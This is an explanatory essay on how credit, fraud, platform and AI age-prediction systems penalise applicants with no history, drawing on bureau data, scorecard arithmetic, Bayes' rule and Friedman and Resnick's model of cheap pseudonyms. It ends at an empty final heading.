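# Absence of history as evidence of risk in automated trust decisions

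## What it means for a decision system to find no history

An automated trust decision is a judgment that software makes, alone or with a person's sign-off, about whether to lend to someone, clear a payment, keep an account open or let an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on somebody's behalf) go ahead. Most systems that make these decisions rely on a record of past behaviour. An applicant with no history, meaning that the system holds no such record for them, often gets worse terms than an applicant with a good record, or is refused outright. This worse treatment is called the newcomer penalty or, in the technical literature, the cold-start penalty. Lending has the best public evidence about the penalty, and fraud scoring has the least.

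When Alina Selyukh, a correspondent for the American radio network NPR, was a new immigrant, her bank refused her a credit card because she had no credit history in the United States. She had a debit card and regular paychecks, and she mentions no missed payments or unpaid debts. She told the story ten years later in a broadcast (Selyukh and Christopher, 2023), just after her colleague Tirzah Christopher, also from abroad, had applied for a card online and been refused instantly. *Welcome to America! Now learn to be in debt* (Christopher and Selyukh, 2023) describes the problem as circular, because people seem to need a credit history to get the credit that would build one. Christopher got around this with a card that required $200 of her own money as a guarantee.

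### No record, thin file, stale record, bad record

A lender who looks up an applicant at a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment data and sells reports on it, can fail to find a good record for four reasons. The bureau may have no record, so the applicant is credit invisible. It may have a thin file, which contains too little to support a reliable score. The record may be stale, with plenty of old entries but nothing recent, as might happen to a retiree who paid off their last loan years ago. Or the record may be bad, with missed payments, debts in collection or a bankruptcy. Only a bad record is evidence of misconduct. In the other three cases the bureau lacks information, and a lender who treats all four alike mistakes that lack of information for evidence against the applicant.

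*Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025), from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sorts American adults by the state of their credit records in December 2020. About 2.7%, or some 7 million people, had no record. Another 3.9% had too little payment history for a score, 5.9% had a stale record and 87.5% had a score. So roughly one adult in eight had no usable score. Most people with bad records have scores, but some do not, because a file containing only debts in collection is usually too thin to score.

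The categories are also less fixed than the percentages suggest, because whether someone has "no record" depends partly on what the people who run the database choose to put in it. In 2015 the CFPB estimated that 25.9 million adults, or 11.0%, were credit invisible in December 2010. Kambara's correction cut that to 13.5 million, or 5.8%. The older data lacked records that contained only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts, so people with such records were counted as invisible. Most of them turned out to have records with too little information to score. The correction also reclassified some people as credit invisible, because the CFPB no longer treats a lender's inquiry alone as a credit record.

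An empty file also doesn't prove that a person has no history. Martin (2026), in *Thin credit files shut out reliable bill payers, Equifax survey finds*, reports a YouGov poll of 1,022 Australian adults in which 26% said they covered costs such as rent and utilities while holding little or no loan or card history in their own name. Among current renters, 58% said they had paid on time for more than five years running. These answers are self-reported, and Equifax, the credit bureau behind the survey, sells a score built on renters' bank transactions, so it has a commercial reason to find that ordinary credit files miss good payers. Even so, a person can pay bills for years and leave nothing in a credit file.

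### The same blank in France and in Australia

How bad an empty record looks depends on what the register contains. France has a register that records only repayment problems. *The National Register of Household Credit Repayment Incidents (FICP)* (2025), a Banque de France leaflet for the public, lists the reasons for an entry. Lenders can report a borrower who misses two monthly repayments, for example, or who still owes €500 on an overdraft 60 days after a demand to pay. The lender must then give notice and wait 30 days before asking for an entry. Households that file for help with debts they cannot manage are also registered. An entry for missed payments is removed once the borrower has paid everything owed, or after five years at the latest.

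A clean result in this register, the best available, therefore covers someone who arrived in Lyon last month, someone who has repaid every loan for thirty years, and someone who defaulted six years ago. CNIL's *Recommandation concernant l'évaluation de la solvabilité* (2026), non-binding guidance from the French data protection authority, notes that the law does not bar lending even to people who are on the list. But CNIL accepts that a lender may also weigh how long the applicant has been a customer, has lived at the same address and has held the same job, and a recent arrival will score low on all of these. The guidance on bank transactions is easier on newcomers. Lenders may look at the last three months, or at up to twelve if the applicant asks, and anyone with a bank account can build up a three-month record fairly quickly.

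Australia used to work in much the same way. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Australia's approach to more comprehensive credit reporting* describes how the old Privacy Act limited bureaus mainly to negative information, such as payments at least 60 days overdue, bounced cheques, court judgments and bankruptcies. The few neutral items they could hold did little for good payers. A bureau could note that a person was currently a lender's customer, but it had to delete the note within 14 days of learning that the account had ended, so the record of a loan repaid without fault soon disappeared. It could keep an overdue payment on file for five years. The government of the day had defended the ban on fuller reporting as a protection of privacy.

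Australia lifted the ban on 12 March 2014, when its new rules began, according to Equifax's *What changes does Comprehensive Credit Reporting bring?* (2018). France had a similar register and similar worries, but one day later its Constitutional Council struck down a plan for a national register of consumer credit. According to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the Council found that the plan could infringe the right to privacy. It objected to the scale of the data, the number of people who could consult it and the weakness of the safeguards.

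Australian Treasury's *Review of Australia's Credit Reporting Framework* (2025) concluded from the evidence it received that fuller reporting had generally improved access to credit, but that people with thin files or impaired credit histories still face barriers. The review groups these people together, and once a register also lists good conduct, an empty record does put someone in roughly the same position as a damaged one. Before 2014, an Australian with a blank file was hard to tell from a model borrower, but the same person now stands out for lacking the good marks that other borrowers have.

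### When a missing record is evidence of risk

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why finding no history can lower the estimated risk in one register and raise it in another. A base rate is the share of a group that turns out bad, for example by defaulting on a loan or defrauding a seller. A prior is the estimate of risk that a system starts from before it has any data on behaviour. When the system has no information about an applicant, not even whether a record exists, a natural prior is the base rate among all applicants.

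Now the system looks and finds no history. In words, the chance that this applicant is bad equals the number of bad applicants who arrive without a record, divided by the number of all applicants, good and bad, who arrive without one. Write B for bad, G for good and N for no history, and read P(N | B) as "the probability of having no history, given that the applicant is bad". Then:

P(B | N) = P(N | B) P(B) / [ P(N | B) P(B) + P(N | G) P(G) ]

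P(B) is the prior. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of bad divided by the chance of good:

P(B | N) / P(G | N) = [ P(N | B) / P(N | G) ] × [ P(B) / P(G) ]

How a missing record changes the estimate of risk depends on the first ratio on the right. If bad applicants are more likely than good ones to arrive without a record, the ratio is above one and the missing record raises the estimate. If both are equally likely to arrive without one, the ratio is one and the estimate stays the same. If good applicants are more likely to arrive without one, the ratio is below one and the missing record lowers the estimate.

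Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 borrowers are bad, a base rate of 5%. A register of defaults lists 30 of the 50 and none of the good borrowers. That leaves 20 bad and 950 good borrowers without an entry, so about 2% of them are bad, and having no entry lowers the estimated risk. Now suppose the law changes and the register also covers good conduct, so that it lists 855 of the 950 good borrowers and 40 of the 50 bad ones. That leaves 10 bad and 95 good borrowers without an entry, so about 9.5% of them are bad, and having no entry raises the estimated risk. The rate rises because most of the good borrowers now have an entry, though the borrowers are the same.

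Bad actors can also deliberately present themselves without a history. In whitewashing, someone drops an identity that has a bad record and returns under a new one. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities and presents them as independent, and new identities usually have no past to show. Both practices raise P(N | B), the probability that a bad actor has no history. People who have no record for innocent reasons, such as being 18 or having just moved country, raise P(N | G), the same probability for good actors. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer will differ from one system to the next.

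### An invented pool of 10,000 applicants

The following example is invented, only to show how the arithmetic can come out. A payment system receives 10,000 applicants without history, each of whom makes one transaction. Most are true newcomers. Some are whitewashers, offenders the system removed who have returned under new names. The rest are fabricated identities, as in a Sybil attack. Among customers with an established record, 3% of transactions go wrong.

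| Applicants without history | Number | Share of transactions that go wrong | Bad transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True newcomers | 8,600 | 2% | 172 |
| Returning offenders | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Fabricated identities | 400 | 95% | 380 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 11.5% | 1,152 |

The pool is nearly four times as risky as the established customers. A system that cannot tell the three groups apart and gives every applicant without history a risk of 11.5% is calibrated, because about 11.5% of those applicants do go wrong. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. With 90,000 established customers included, people without history account for 30% of all the bad transactions and about 9% of the good ones. The ratio of these shares is a little over three, well above one, so a missing record is evidence of risk here.

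The 11.5% risk is accurate as an average for the pool, but nobody in the pool actually has that risk. The true newcomers, who make up 86% of it, are safer than the established customers, yet the system rates them almost six times as risky as they are. It rates the returning offenders and fabricated identities as far less risky than they are. If the system refuses the whole pool, it prevents 1,152 bad transactions and loses 8,848 good ones, nearly all from true newcomers.

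Even without the fabricated identities, adding about 150 returning offenders to the 8,600 true newcomers, fewer than one applicant in fifty, would make the pool as risky as the established customers. The average risk of people without history can therefore be a poor guide to the risk of the honest ones, whether that average is high or low. The 2% figure is invented, so it does not establish how safe real newcomers are, but *Immigration and Credit in America* (Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins, 2025) reports that immigrants, who start without an American credit history, have higher average credit scores at thirty than non-immigrants do.

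People who agree on this arithmetic still disagree about how a system should treat applicants with no history. Some would distrust newcomers, arguing that the pool really is riskier and that a whitewasher would present exactly such a blank record. Others treat the gap as uncertainty and would start small and learn quickly, without presuming that the applicant is bad. Some would forbid the penalty because it penalizes honest people for what strangers did, when all they share is an empty record. Others would replace history with another form of assurance, such as a verified identity, a person willing to vouch for the newcomer, or a deposit like the $200 that Christopher put down for her first card.

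## How credit, fraud and account systems penalise newcomers

A missing record can turn into a penalty in four ways. A company may apply a hard rule, such as refusing anyone who has no score. A score's designers may treat "missing" as a separate category with its own points. They may use a feature that grows only with time, such as account age, so that newcomers start at the bottom however well they behave. Or a system may fall back on a cautious default when its model's prediction about someone is uncertain. The first three are easiest to see in lending, because American scoring companies publish some of their rules.

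### Too new to score

FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, scores only files that meet certain conditions. *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, published by FICO, requires at least one account that has been open for six months or more and at least one that a lender has reported to the bureau in the past six months. Nothing in the file may indicate that the borrower has died. If a file fails any of these conditions, the lender receives an exclusion code instead of a score. FICO (2025) lists these codes for each of the three national bureaus. Equifax has separate codes for a dead borrower, a file with no loan or card accounts, a file with too little history and a file without an update in six months.

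An exclusion code means the applicant has no score, and each lender's policy determines whether that leads to a refusal. FICO's *Today's “No Hit” Applicant May Be Tomorrow’s Profitable Long-Term Customer* reports that many lenders automatically decline "no-hit" applicants, people for whom the bureau search finds no file at all, or send them to an expensive manual review.

In a post about its minimum conditions, FICO defends the six-month wait by arguing that models built only on sparse or outdated data predict less reliably, and that without the wait people would get a score before they had made a single payment. At any time, about 2.5 million Americans have a new account and less than six months of repayments. FICO's argument is a decent reason to withhold a score, but a weaker reason for a lender to reject the applicant, since a lender can check income or bank statements, or start with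 a small credit line.

The number of people these rules affect is hard to count. The CFPB estimates how many people are credit invisible by subtracting the number of credit records from the Census figure for adults, so every record missing from its data adds one person to the estimate. Kambara's correction of June 2025 added the missing records, which cut the estimate for 2010 by about half. Most of the difference moved to the estimate of people who had a record but no score, which rose from 17.2 million to 29.7 million.

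The corrected figures for 2020 are 7 million people with no credit record and about 25 million with an unscored one, so nearly four in five Americans without a score had a record. Jennifer Tescher, who runs the non-profit Financial Health Network, said in American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* that this group is now the more important one to focus on. A chart in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) labels all 25 million as "thin file", but on Kambara's percentages about 15 million of them have stale records, which may once have been long and good. FICO's article for lenders on no-hit applicants wrongly puts the number of credit-invisible American adults at 25 million.

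### A looser rule and what it yields

VantageScore, a competing company that the three bureaus set up, drops the six-month conditions. Its 4.0 model can score a file that is only weeks old, or one not updated for half a year. VantageScore's *4.0 Fact Sheet* (2021) put the gain at about 40 million people, and the product page now gives 33 million. The fact sheet labels this group "credit invisibles", which is misleading because the model works from bureau files and cannot score a person who has none.

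Few of the 33 million are newcomers. FICO's *Getting More Americans Into Homes Is the Goal* divides them into 2 million who are new to credit, 24 million who have stopped using it, and 7 million whose files hold only bad entries such as debts in collection. FICO is criticising a rival here, and its claim that the 24 million chose to leave credit is hard to reconcile with its own post on minimum conditions, which estimated that over half of a smaller dormant group had lost access to it. But the figure of 2 million new borrowers is close to FICO's own count of 2.5 million, and it suggests that dropping the wait helps newcomers much less than the 33 million total implies.

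The files of the 7 million people with only bad entries can mislead in another way. FICO's introduction explains that American landlords and utility companies often don't report on-time payments. But they can report unpaid bills or pass them to a debt collector, whose entry does reach the file. A renter who has never borrowed can therefore pay on time for ten years, miss one bill, and end up with a file that contains only that bill.

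A looser rule also doesn't guarantee a good score. In VantageScore's 2021 figures, about 10 million of the 40 million newly scored people reached 620 or more, on a scale from 300 to 850. FICO, citing VantageScore's data, says none of the 33 million reaches 700. Under the looser rule, most of these people get a low score instead of an exclusion code, and some lenders will refuse them because of that score. The section on newcomers' risk covers whether these low scores accurately reflect repayment.

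Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy home loans from lenders, acquired nearly two million new mortgages between September 2024 and September 2025, and only 1,388 of the borrowers lacked a classic FICO score. FICO also cites this figure in its defence, as a sign that people without scores aren't looking for mortgages. But the number would be much the same if they wanted mortgages and lenders refused them, or if they expected a refusal and never applied.

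### How a scorecard gives points to a gap

Once a lender is willing to score a newcomer, the penalty moves into the arithmetic. Many lenders use a scorecard, a table that awards points for each fact about an applicant. To set the points, analysts sort past borrowers into groups and compare the share of all good borrowers who fall in a group with the share of all bad borrowers who fall in it. The logarithm of this ratio is the group's weight of evidence (WOE):

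WOE = ln( share of good borrowers in the group / share of bad borrowers in the group )

For a group whose data are missing, the ratio inside the brackets is the reciprocal of the first ratio in the previous section's odds formula. A positive value means the group is safer than average, and a negative value means it is riskier.

MathWorks' *Credit Scorecard Modeling with Missing Values*, a guide to the company's statistical software, describes an option that puts all missing values for a feature into a separate group, labelled "missing", and keeps them there throughout the modelling process. The group's points depend on its weight of evidence and on the weight the model gives to the feature as a whole.

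Suppose a lender has 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 9,500 repaid and 500 defaulted. An average borrower gets 600 points, and each doubling of the odds of repayment adds 20.

| Feature | Group | Share of good borrowers | Share of bad borrowers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | All on time | 80% | 40% | +20 |
| Repayment record | Some late | 10% | 40% | −40 |
| Repayment record | Missing | 10% | 20% | −20 |
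| Age of oldest account | Over 10 years | 40% | 20% | +20 |
| Age of oldest account | 2 to 10 years | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Age of oldest account | Under 2 years, or no account | 20% | 40% | −20 |

Suppose every applicant starts on 600 points. An applicant with no history loses 20 for the missing repayment record and 20 for having no account, and ends on 560. An applicant who has paid late, but whose oldest account goes back twelve years, loses 40 for the late payment and gains 20 for the account's age, and ends on 580. If the lender's cut-off is 570, it accepts the late payer and refuses the newcomer.

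The newcomer's score is also too low, judging by the lender's own data. The "missing" group consists of 950 people who repaid and 100 who defaulted, a default rate of about 9.5%, which corresponds to a score of 580. The newcomer's score of 560 corresponds to a risk of about 17%, because the scorecard counts one fact against the newcomer twice. Analysts usually fit all the features together with logistic regression, which would shrink the weights and remove some of the double counting. The more features a score has that measure newness, the more its fairness to newcomers depends on fitting them together.

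Analysts can also replace missing data with a typical value. In another worked example from MathWorks, customers whose age is missing are given the median age of the training data. They earn about 100 points, the same as customers aged 40 to 45, while customers of 58 or over earn about 150. In the invented scorecard, filling the missing repayment record with the most common answer, "all on time", would raise the newcomer's score to 600, which implies a risk of 5%. That estimate is too low. The same applicant can score 560, 580 or 600, depending on choices they are never told about.

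If the newcomer gets a loan anyway and pays on time, the repayment record moves from "missing" to "all on time" and the score rises to 600. But the age feature improves only as the account gets older, so the score doesn't reach 620 until the account is two years old, or 640 until it is ten.

### The price of a short history

Real credit scores use time in the same way. FICO says length of history makes up about 15% of a score, against 35% for payment history and 30% for amounts owed. The length-of-history portion can take into account the ages of the oldest and newest accounts, the average age of all accounts, and how long ago the borrower last used certain accounts. VantageScore bases 20% of its score on the age of accounts and the mix of account types together, and 41% on payment history.

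The 15% weight on length of credit history probably understates the penalty for being new. It describes how much the category matters in general, and FICO warns that the importance of any factor depends on the rest of the file. Another 10% of a FICO score concerns new credit, including how long ago the borrower last opened an account, and 10% concerns the mix of accounts, which is hard to show with a single card. Even so, FICO says a beginner can get a score good enough for a loan, though the very highest ranges are difficult to reach.

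Borrowers see these features in the reason codes that come with a score. FICO's codes include "Length of time accounts have been established", "Account payment history is too new to rate" and "Too few accounts currently paid as agreed". VantageScore's include "Oldest account was opened too recently" and "Lack of account information". None of these describes anything the borrower did wrong.

A newcomer to credit who tries to fix one weakness in their score can create another. If their only card is two years old, opening a second cuts the average age of their accounts to one year. The lender's inquiry and the recent opening may also count against them. FICO says that opening several accounts quickly signals more risk in people without a long credit history.

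VantageScore conflates two arguments when it explains why recently opened accounts lower a score. It says that their history is too short to demonstrate responsible behaviour, and that a person with several new accounts may be taking on too much debt. The first argument rests on a lack of evidence, while the second is a claim about behaviour that could be true or false. A 19-year-old with one new card fits only the first, yet may lose points in the same way as somebody who has opened five.

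FICO tells consumers that someone with no credit cards tends to be a higher risk than someone who has managed cards responsibly. That is almost bound to be true, because the second group includes only people who have handled credit well. The useful comparison for a lender would be between people without cards and everyone who has been given one, including those who later defaulted.

### What lenders tell the people they refuse

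American law gives refused credit applicants a right to the reasons. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which contains sample notices for lenders, includes a checklist of common reasons. It lists "No credit file" and "Limited credit experience" separately from "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" and "Bankruptcy". The sample notice for lenders who use a scoring system includes "Insufficient credit experience". Citi's *Does Getting Denied for a Credit Card Hurt Your Credit?* lists limited credit history among the common reasons for a refusal, along with low scores, high use of existing credit and insufficient income.

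The checklist also includes other time-based reasons, such as length of employment, length of residence and temporary residence. The appendix mentions "no deposit relationship with us" as a reason that a lender might need to add. All of these can apply to an immigrant at once because they arrived recently.

In these notices, a lender must state the factors it actually used, not just tick the nearest box. But it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A newcomer therefore learns that a thin record was the problem, but not how much more history would have been enough.

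### Scores for people with no file

Some companies sell scores for applicants whom standard scores leave out. FICO Score XD uses alternative data, meaning records from outside the ordinary credit file, such as phone and utility payments. LexisNexis' *RiskView Scoring Models* describes a set of scores ranging from 501 to 900 that a lender can use whether or not the applicant has a traditional credit history.

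FICO's article on no-hit applicants, who have no credit file, makes the commercial case for scoring them. Among those Score XD can score, 47% come out above 620, against 37% of people who opened their first account less than six months ago. On this evidence, the applicants with no file look better than those who have just started one. FICO also modelled the use of Score XD by a card issuer that automatically declined all credit invisible applicants. It assumed that half would be scorable and that 47% of those would pass, which is a little under a quarter of the whole group. In the model, approvals of suitable borrowers without traditional scores could rise by as much as 400%. These are forecasts from the seller of the score, and they cover scores and approvals but not how many of the extra borrowers would repay. They do show that the issuer could have replaced its blanket refusal with a tool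 it was already paying for.

### Fraud checks

Fraud systems use newness at least as heavily, as far as outsiders can tell, but their operators publish far less. The clearest public documents describe what data the systems exchange. EMV 3-D Secure, a standard from the card networks' joint body EMVCo, lets an online shop send data about a purchase to the shopper's card issuer. One field gives the age of the shopper's account with the shop. Its options are no account (guest checkout), created during this purchase, under 30 days, 30 to 60 days, and over 60 days. Other fields record how long ago the shopper added the card to the account and first used the delivery address.

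Like the invented scorecard, these fields include a category for missing data and a feature that grows with time. But the specification assigns no points, so each bank decides how much a new account matters and whether to let the payment through, ask the shopper for proof of identity, or decline.

Other signals follow the same pattern. Stripe, a payment company, lets shops write blocking rules based on the time since a card or email address first appeared in its records, so a shop can refuse a card because it is new to Stripe. CAMARA, an open-source project that mobile operators support, has designed a service that lets a company ask whether a customer has held a phone line since a given date. Fraud-prevention companies recognise returning phones and browsers by their technical traits, and can flag devices that are new to them.

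Email has some of the most transparent rules. Spamhaus, whose blocklists many mail providers use, lists newly registered and newly active domains for 24 hours. Some mail servers use greylisting, which means they temporarily reject a message from an unfamiliar sender and accept it if the sender's server tries again later. Ordinary mail servers retry automatically, but much bulk spam software historically did not. Both rules affect every newcomer, honest or not, but the penalty is a known delay of minutes or hours that ends by itself.

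Banks and fraud vendors don't generally publish how much weight they give to a new account, email address, phone number or device when they screen card payments, or what share of honest newcomers they turn away. A shopper whose payment fails often sees only a generic message that the bank declined it. The companies have a reason for secrecy, since a fraudster who knew the exact thresholds could open accounts in advance and let them age. The public can see that newness counts against shoppers but has no good way to measure by how much.

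### Limits on new accounts

Online platforms more often let newcomers in but restrict what they can do. On the English Wikipedia, an account must normally be four days old and have made ten edits before it can create an article directly or edit lightly protected pages. PayPal may hold a new seller's payments for up to 21 days. These exposure caps limit the damage or loss a newcomer can cause. They apply to every newcomer, but honest users can see when the restrictions will end, at least when the platform publishes the threshold.

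YouTube creators can unlock advanced features, such as higher daily upload limits, either by building up sufficient channel history or by providing ID or a short video for verification. A newcomer who is willing to hand over personal data therefore doesn't need a history.

Money can only partly replace history in the tiers that AI companies set for software developers. In 2025 OpenAI capped developers in its lowest paid tier at $100 of use a month and those in its highest at $200,000. To reach the highest tier, a developer had to have paid $1,000 and made a first payment at least 30 days earlier. A well-funded newcomer could pay the $1,000 in an afternoon but still had to wait a month.

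### When the model is unsure about age

The cautious default is easiest to see outside finance, in ChatGPT's age prediction. ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if it seems to, limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI was following YouTube, according to the technology site Android Authority, and YouTube had also named account longevity as a signal.

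OpenAI uses account age to help predict whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, but does not publish how much weight it carries. A long-standing account is mild evidence of an older user. A new account has no usage patterns yet, so the model has little to go on and the default for uncertain cases matters. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said it would use the under-18 experience if it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information. Its January 2026 announcement used softer wording, promising "a safer experience" in such cases. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists account age as a signal but mentions no default for uncertain cases, so it is unclear whether the rule still applies.

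If it does, an adult with a new account could get a teenager's version of ChatGPT only because the model had too little information about them. The harm is smaller than that of a refused loan. The account stays active, and an adult can lift the restrictions by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account. Verification may be less certain than OpenAI's announcement suggested. In January 2026 the company said that wrongly placed adults would always have a fast way to confirm their age. According to its help page, the availability of verification varies by account, though adults moved into the teen version by an updated prediction can verify at any time.

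## The case for distrusting newcomers

Two arguments support treating a missing record as a bad sign. The information argument is that people with good records show them, so someone who shows nothing probably has something to hide. The incentive argument is that if a system treats newcomers well, anyone who misbehaves can come back as a newcomer. The incentive argument is stronger because it holds even when every newcomer is honest.

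### Why silence can count against someone

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the information argument in 1981, in work on what sellers reveal about the quality of their goods. It also applies to borrowers. Suppose a lender faces four applicants whose records imply default risks of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Each can show their record at no cost, nobody can forge one, and the lender knows that all four have one. If nobody shows a record, the lender can only assign each applicant the average risk, 9%. The 1% and 5% applicants do better by showing their records, so they do. The average risk of the remaining two is 15%, so the 10% applicant also gains by showing their record. Only the 20% applicant is left, and the lender can infer that applicant's risk without seeing the record.

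This reasoning assumes that every good applicant has a record to show. Suppose instead that there are 20 applicants at each of the four risk levels, plus 20 newcomers who have no record and an average risk of 5%. The 20% applicants now have a reason to withhold their records so that the lender can't tell them from newcomers. The two groups' average risk is 12.5%, so the lender treats the newcomers as two and a half times as risky as they are and gives the worst borrowers a discount. With 180 newcomers instead of 20, the 10% applicants would withhold their records too. The average risk of everyone without a visible record would then be about 6.8%, which makes a missing record only weak evidence of risk.

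The argument also depends on applicants being able to choose what to reveal. A borrower with a bad credit file usually can't hide it from a lender who checks the bureau, so in ordinary lending an empty search result rarely means that the borrower chose to stay silent. The argument fits better when a seller could link a profile from another marketplace and doesn't, or when a borrower declines to share bank transactions. It also fits whitewashing, because people who drop a name are choosing not to reveal what they did under it.

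### A game in which anyone can start again

The incentive argument comes from Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. One of their examples is a woman who faked an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group expelled her she joined another, each time as a newcomer whose history the members didn't know.

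Their model reduces this to a repeated game that pairs players at random in each period to play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If both defect, both get 0. A player therefore gets 1 more in that period by defecting, whatever the other player does, and each defection lowers the pair's total by 1.

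At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leave for reasons of their own, and the same number of new players arrive. With α at 0.1, a player stays for ten periods on average. Everyone can see what each name has done, but a player can take a new name for free at the start of any period, and nobody can tell that player from a true newcomer. Friedman and Resnick measure welfare as the average payoff per player per period, which is 1 if everyone always cooperates and 0 if everyone always defects.

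An equilibrium in this game is a convention that no player can gain by breaking alone. One natural convention is to cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the convention last time, and to defect against anyone who broke it. When names are permanent, this keeps everyone cooperating. A player who cheats gains 1 today but loses 2 in the next period, when the partner defects and the cheat gets −1 instead of 1. The cheat is still in the game next period with probability 1 − α, so cheating brings no net gain on average as long as no more than half the players leave each period.

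This convention fails when players can change their names for free. A player can defect, take a new name, and avoid the punishment of 2 because the next partner cooperates with newcomers. Someone who does this every period earns 2 each time, while honest players earn 1. If everyone does it, everyone earns 0.

### Why collective punishment breaks down

Under a harsher convention, all players cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on all of them defect forever. A cheat can't escape the punishment by changing names, because it applies to everyone. Cheating gains a player 1 now and loses them 1 in every later period, so it doesn't benefit anyone who expects to stay for at least one more period on average. Newcomers get full trust, and welfare is 1.

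This convention lasts only until someone defects. Friedman and Resnick add a small probability ε that a player defects by accident, for example because a connection drops in the middle of a game. With 10,000 players and one slip per thousand moves, the chance of a period without a slip is about 1 in 22,000. Cooperation would almost certainly end after the first period, and welfare over the life of the game would fall to 0. A malicious player could also end cooperation on purpose, and Friedman and Resnick think a large system would probably include people who would do so for fun.

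A forgiving version, in which everyone defects for a few periods and then returns to cooperation, doesn't help a large population. Someone makes a mistake in nearly every period, so cooperation rarely resumes.

### Paying dues

Paying dues is a convention under which newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a record. In the model, newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do veterans, meaning players with a history under their current name. When a veteran in good standing meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates, and the veteran defects in periods chosen by a public random signal. Defecting in those periods does not harm the veteran's standing. A player who breaks the convention can do no better than take a new name and pay dues again.

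The dues have to be just large enough to make a new name unattractive. Write q for the share of periods in which veterans collect. A cheat gains 1 today and, if still present next period, must play as a newcomer. If dues are due, there are two cases. With probability 1 − α the cheat meets a veteran and gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. With probability α the cheat meets another newcomer and gets 1, where a veteran would have collected 2, a loss of 1. With a large population and very rare mistakes, cheating stops paying when

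(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] = 1, which gives q = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)]

When a veteran defects against a newcomer, the pair's total payoff falls by 1. Given how often this happens, welfare is 1 − α/(2 − α), so the loss depends on how quickly players come and go.

| Players leaving each period (α) | Average stay in periods | Share of periods in which veterans collect dues | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
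| 1% | 100 | 51% | 0.995 |
| 10% | 10 | 58% | 0.947 |
| 25% | 4 | 76% | 0.857 |

Distrusting newcomers still works when players make mistakes, because only the player who made the mistake is punished. That player loses their good reputation and is treated as a newcomer again, while everyone else carries on as before.

In practice, newcomers' dues take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and new sellers who have to accept lower prices. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first and hope the other would reciprocate.

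None of this depends on newcomers being bad. All the players in the basic model are alike, and in equilibrium nobody cheats on purpose except to collect the dues. A new name belongs to a true newcomer, to someone who cheated by mistake, or to someone who lost their old name by accident. Veterans exploit newcomers anyway, because without the dues players would gain by cheating and starting over under a new name. In an earlier manuscript of the paper, Friedman and Resnick (1999) remark that when name changes are almost free, a good reputation is valuable but a bad one doesn't stick. Such a system can motivate people only by treating those with a good record better than those without one.

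In the invented pool of 10,000 applicants, whitewashers and fabricated identities made newcomers look risky on average. A system that finds few whitewashers in its own pool can't conclude from this that it can drop the penalty on newcomers, because the penalty may be the reason there are so few.

### No convention does much better

Friedman and Resnick also prove that paying dues is close to the best that any convention can do. If fewer than 30% of players leave each period, then for any welfare level above 1 − α/(2 − α), no equilibrium reaches that level when mistakes are rare enough and the population is large enough that many mistakes still happen every period.

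The proof has two main steps. First, veterans must on average do enough better than newcomers that nobody wants to defect and return under a new name. Threatening to treat next period's newcomers worse whenever someone cheats today would deter almost nobody, because in a large population with constant mistakes, one extra defection barely changes what the next newcomers face. Second, having veterans defect against newcomers creates the gap with the smallest loss in total payoff. Each such defection lowers the newcomer's payoff by 2 and raises the veteran's by 1, so the total falls by only 1. A defection between two veterans lowers the total by the same amount and makes being a veteran less attractive.

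In any equilibrium close to the best, nearly all defections must therefore be by veterans against newcomers. Friedman and Resnick conclude that a slow start, in which newcomers play for low stakes until they have a reputation, is less efficient than dues that pass from newcomers to veterans. In lending, a higher interest rate is closer to dues, because the lender receives what the newcomer loses, while a refusal or a tiny credit line destroys value that both sides could have shared. But newcomers in the model are no more dangerous than anyone else, so the comparison leaves out a real advantage of low stakes, which is that they limit a system's exposure to riskier newcomers.

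### The cost to honest newcomers

The obvious objection to dues is that they punish people who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick agree that punishing true newcomers is wasteful, and they describe distrust of newcomers as an inherent social cost of easy identity changes. They claim that a system with free names can't avoid this cost, not that newcomers deserve it.

The model also understates what newcomers would often lose in practice, because everyone who stays becomes a veteran and gains at the expense of later arrivals. With α at 0.1, a newcomer loses about 1.05 in the first period, which cancels the whole gain from cooperating, and on average recovers about half of that later. An immigrant who pays a high interest rate on a first credit card has no such chance to recover the money from later immigrants. Even within the model, one newcomer in ten leaves after a single period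 and recovers nothing.

Players in the basic model also cannot refuse to join. Friedman and Resnick point out that if some people gain less than others from taking part, the best level of dues would keep some of them out and still fail to deter others from defecting regularly. In one case, a girl who said she was 15 deceived a support group for parents of premature babies for months. The members then agreed to let a coordinator check that everyone really was such a parent. The suspicion put off some newcomers, and nobody can say how many of them were honest parents.

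### What happens when an assumption fails

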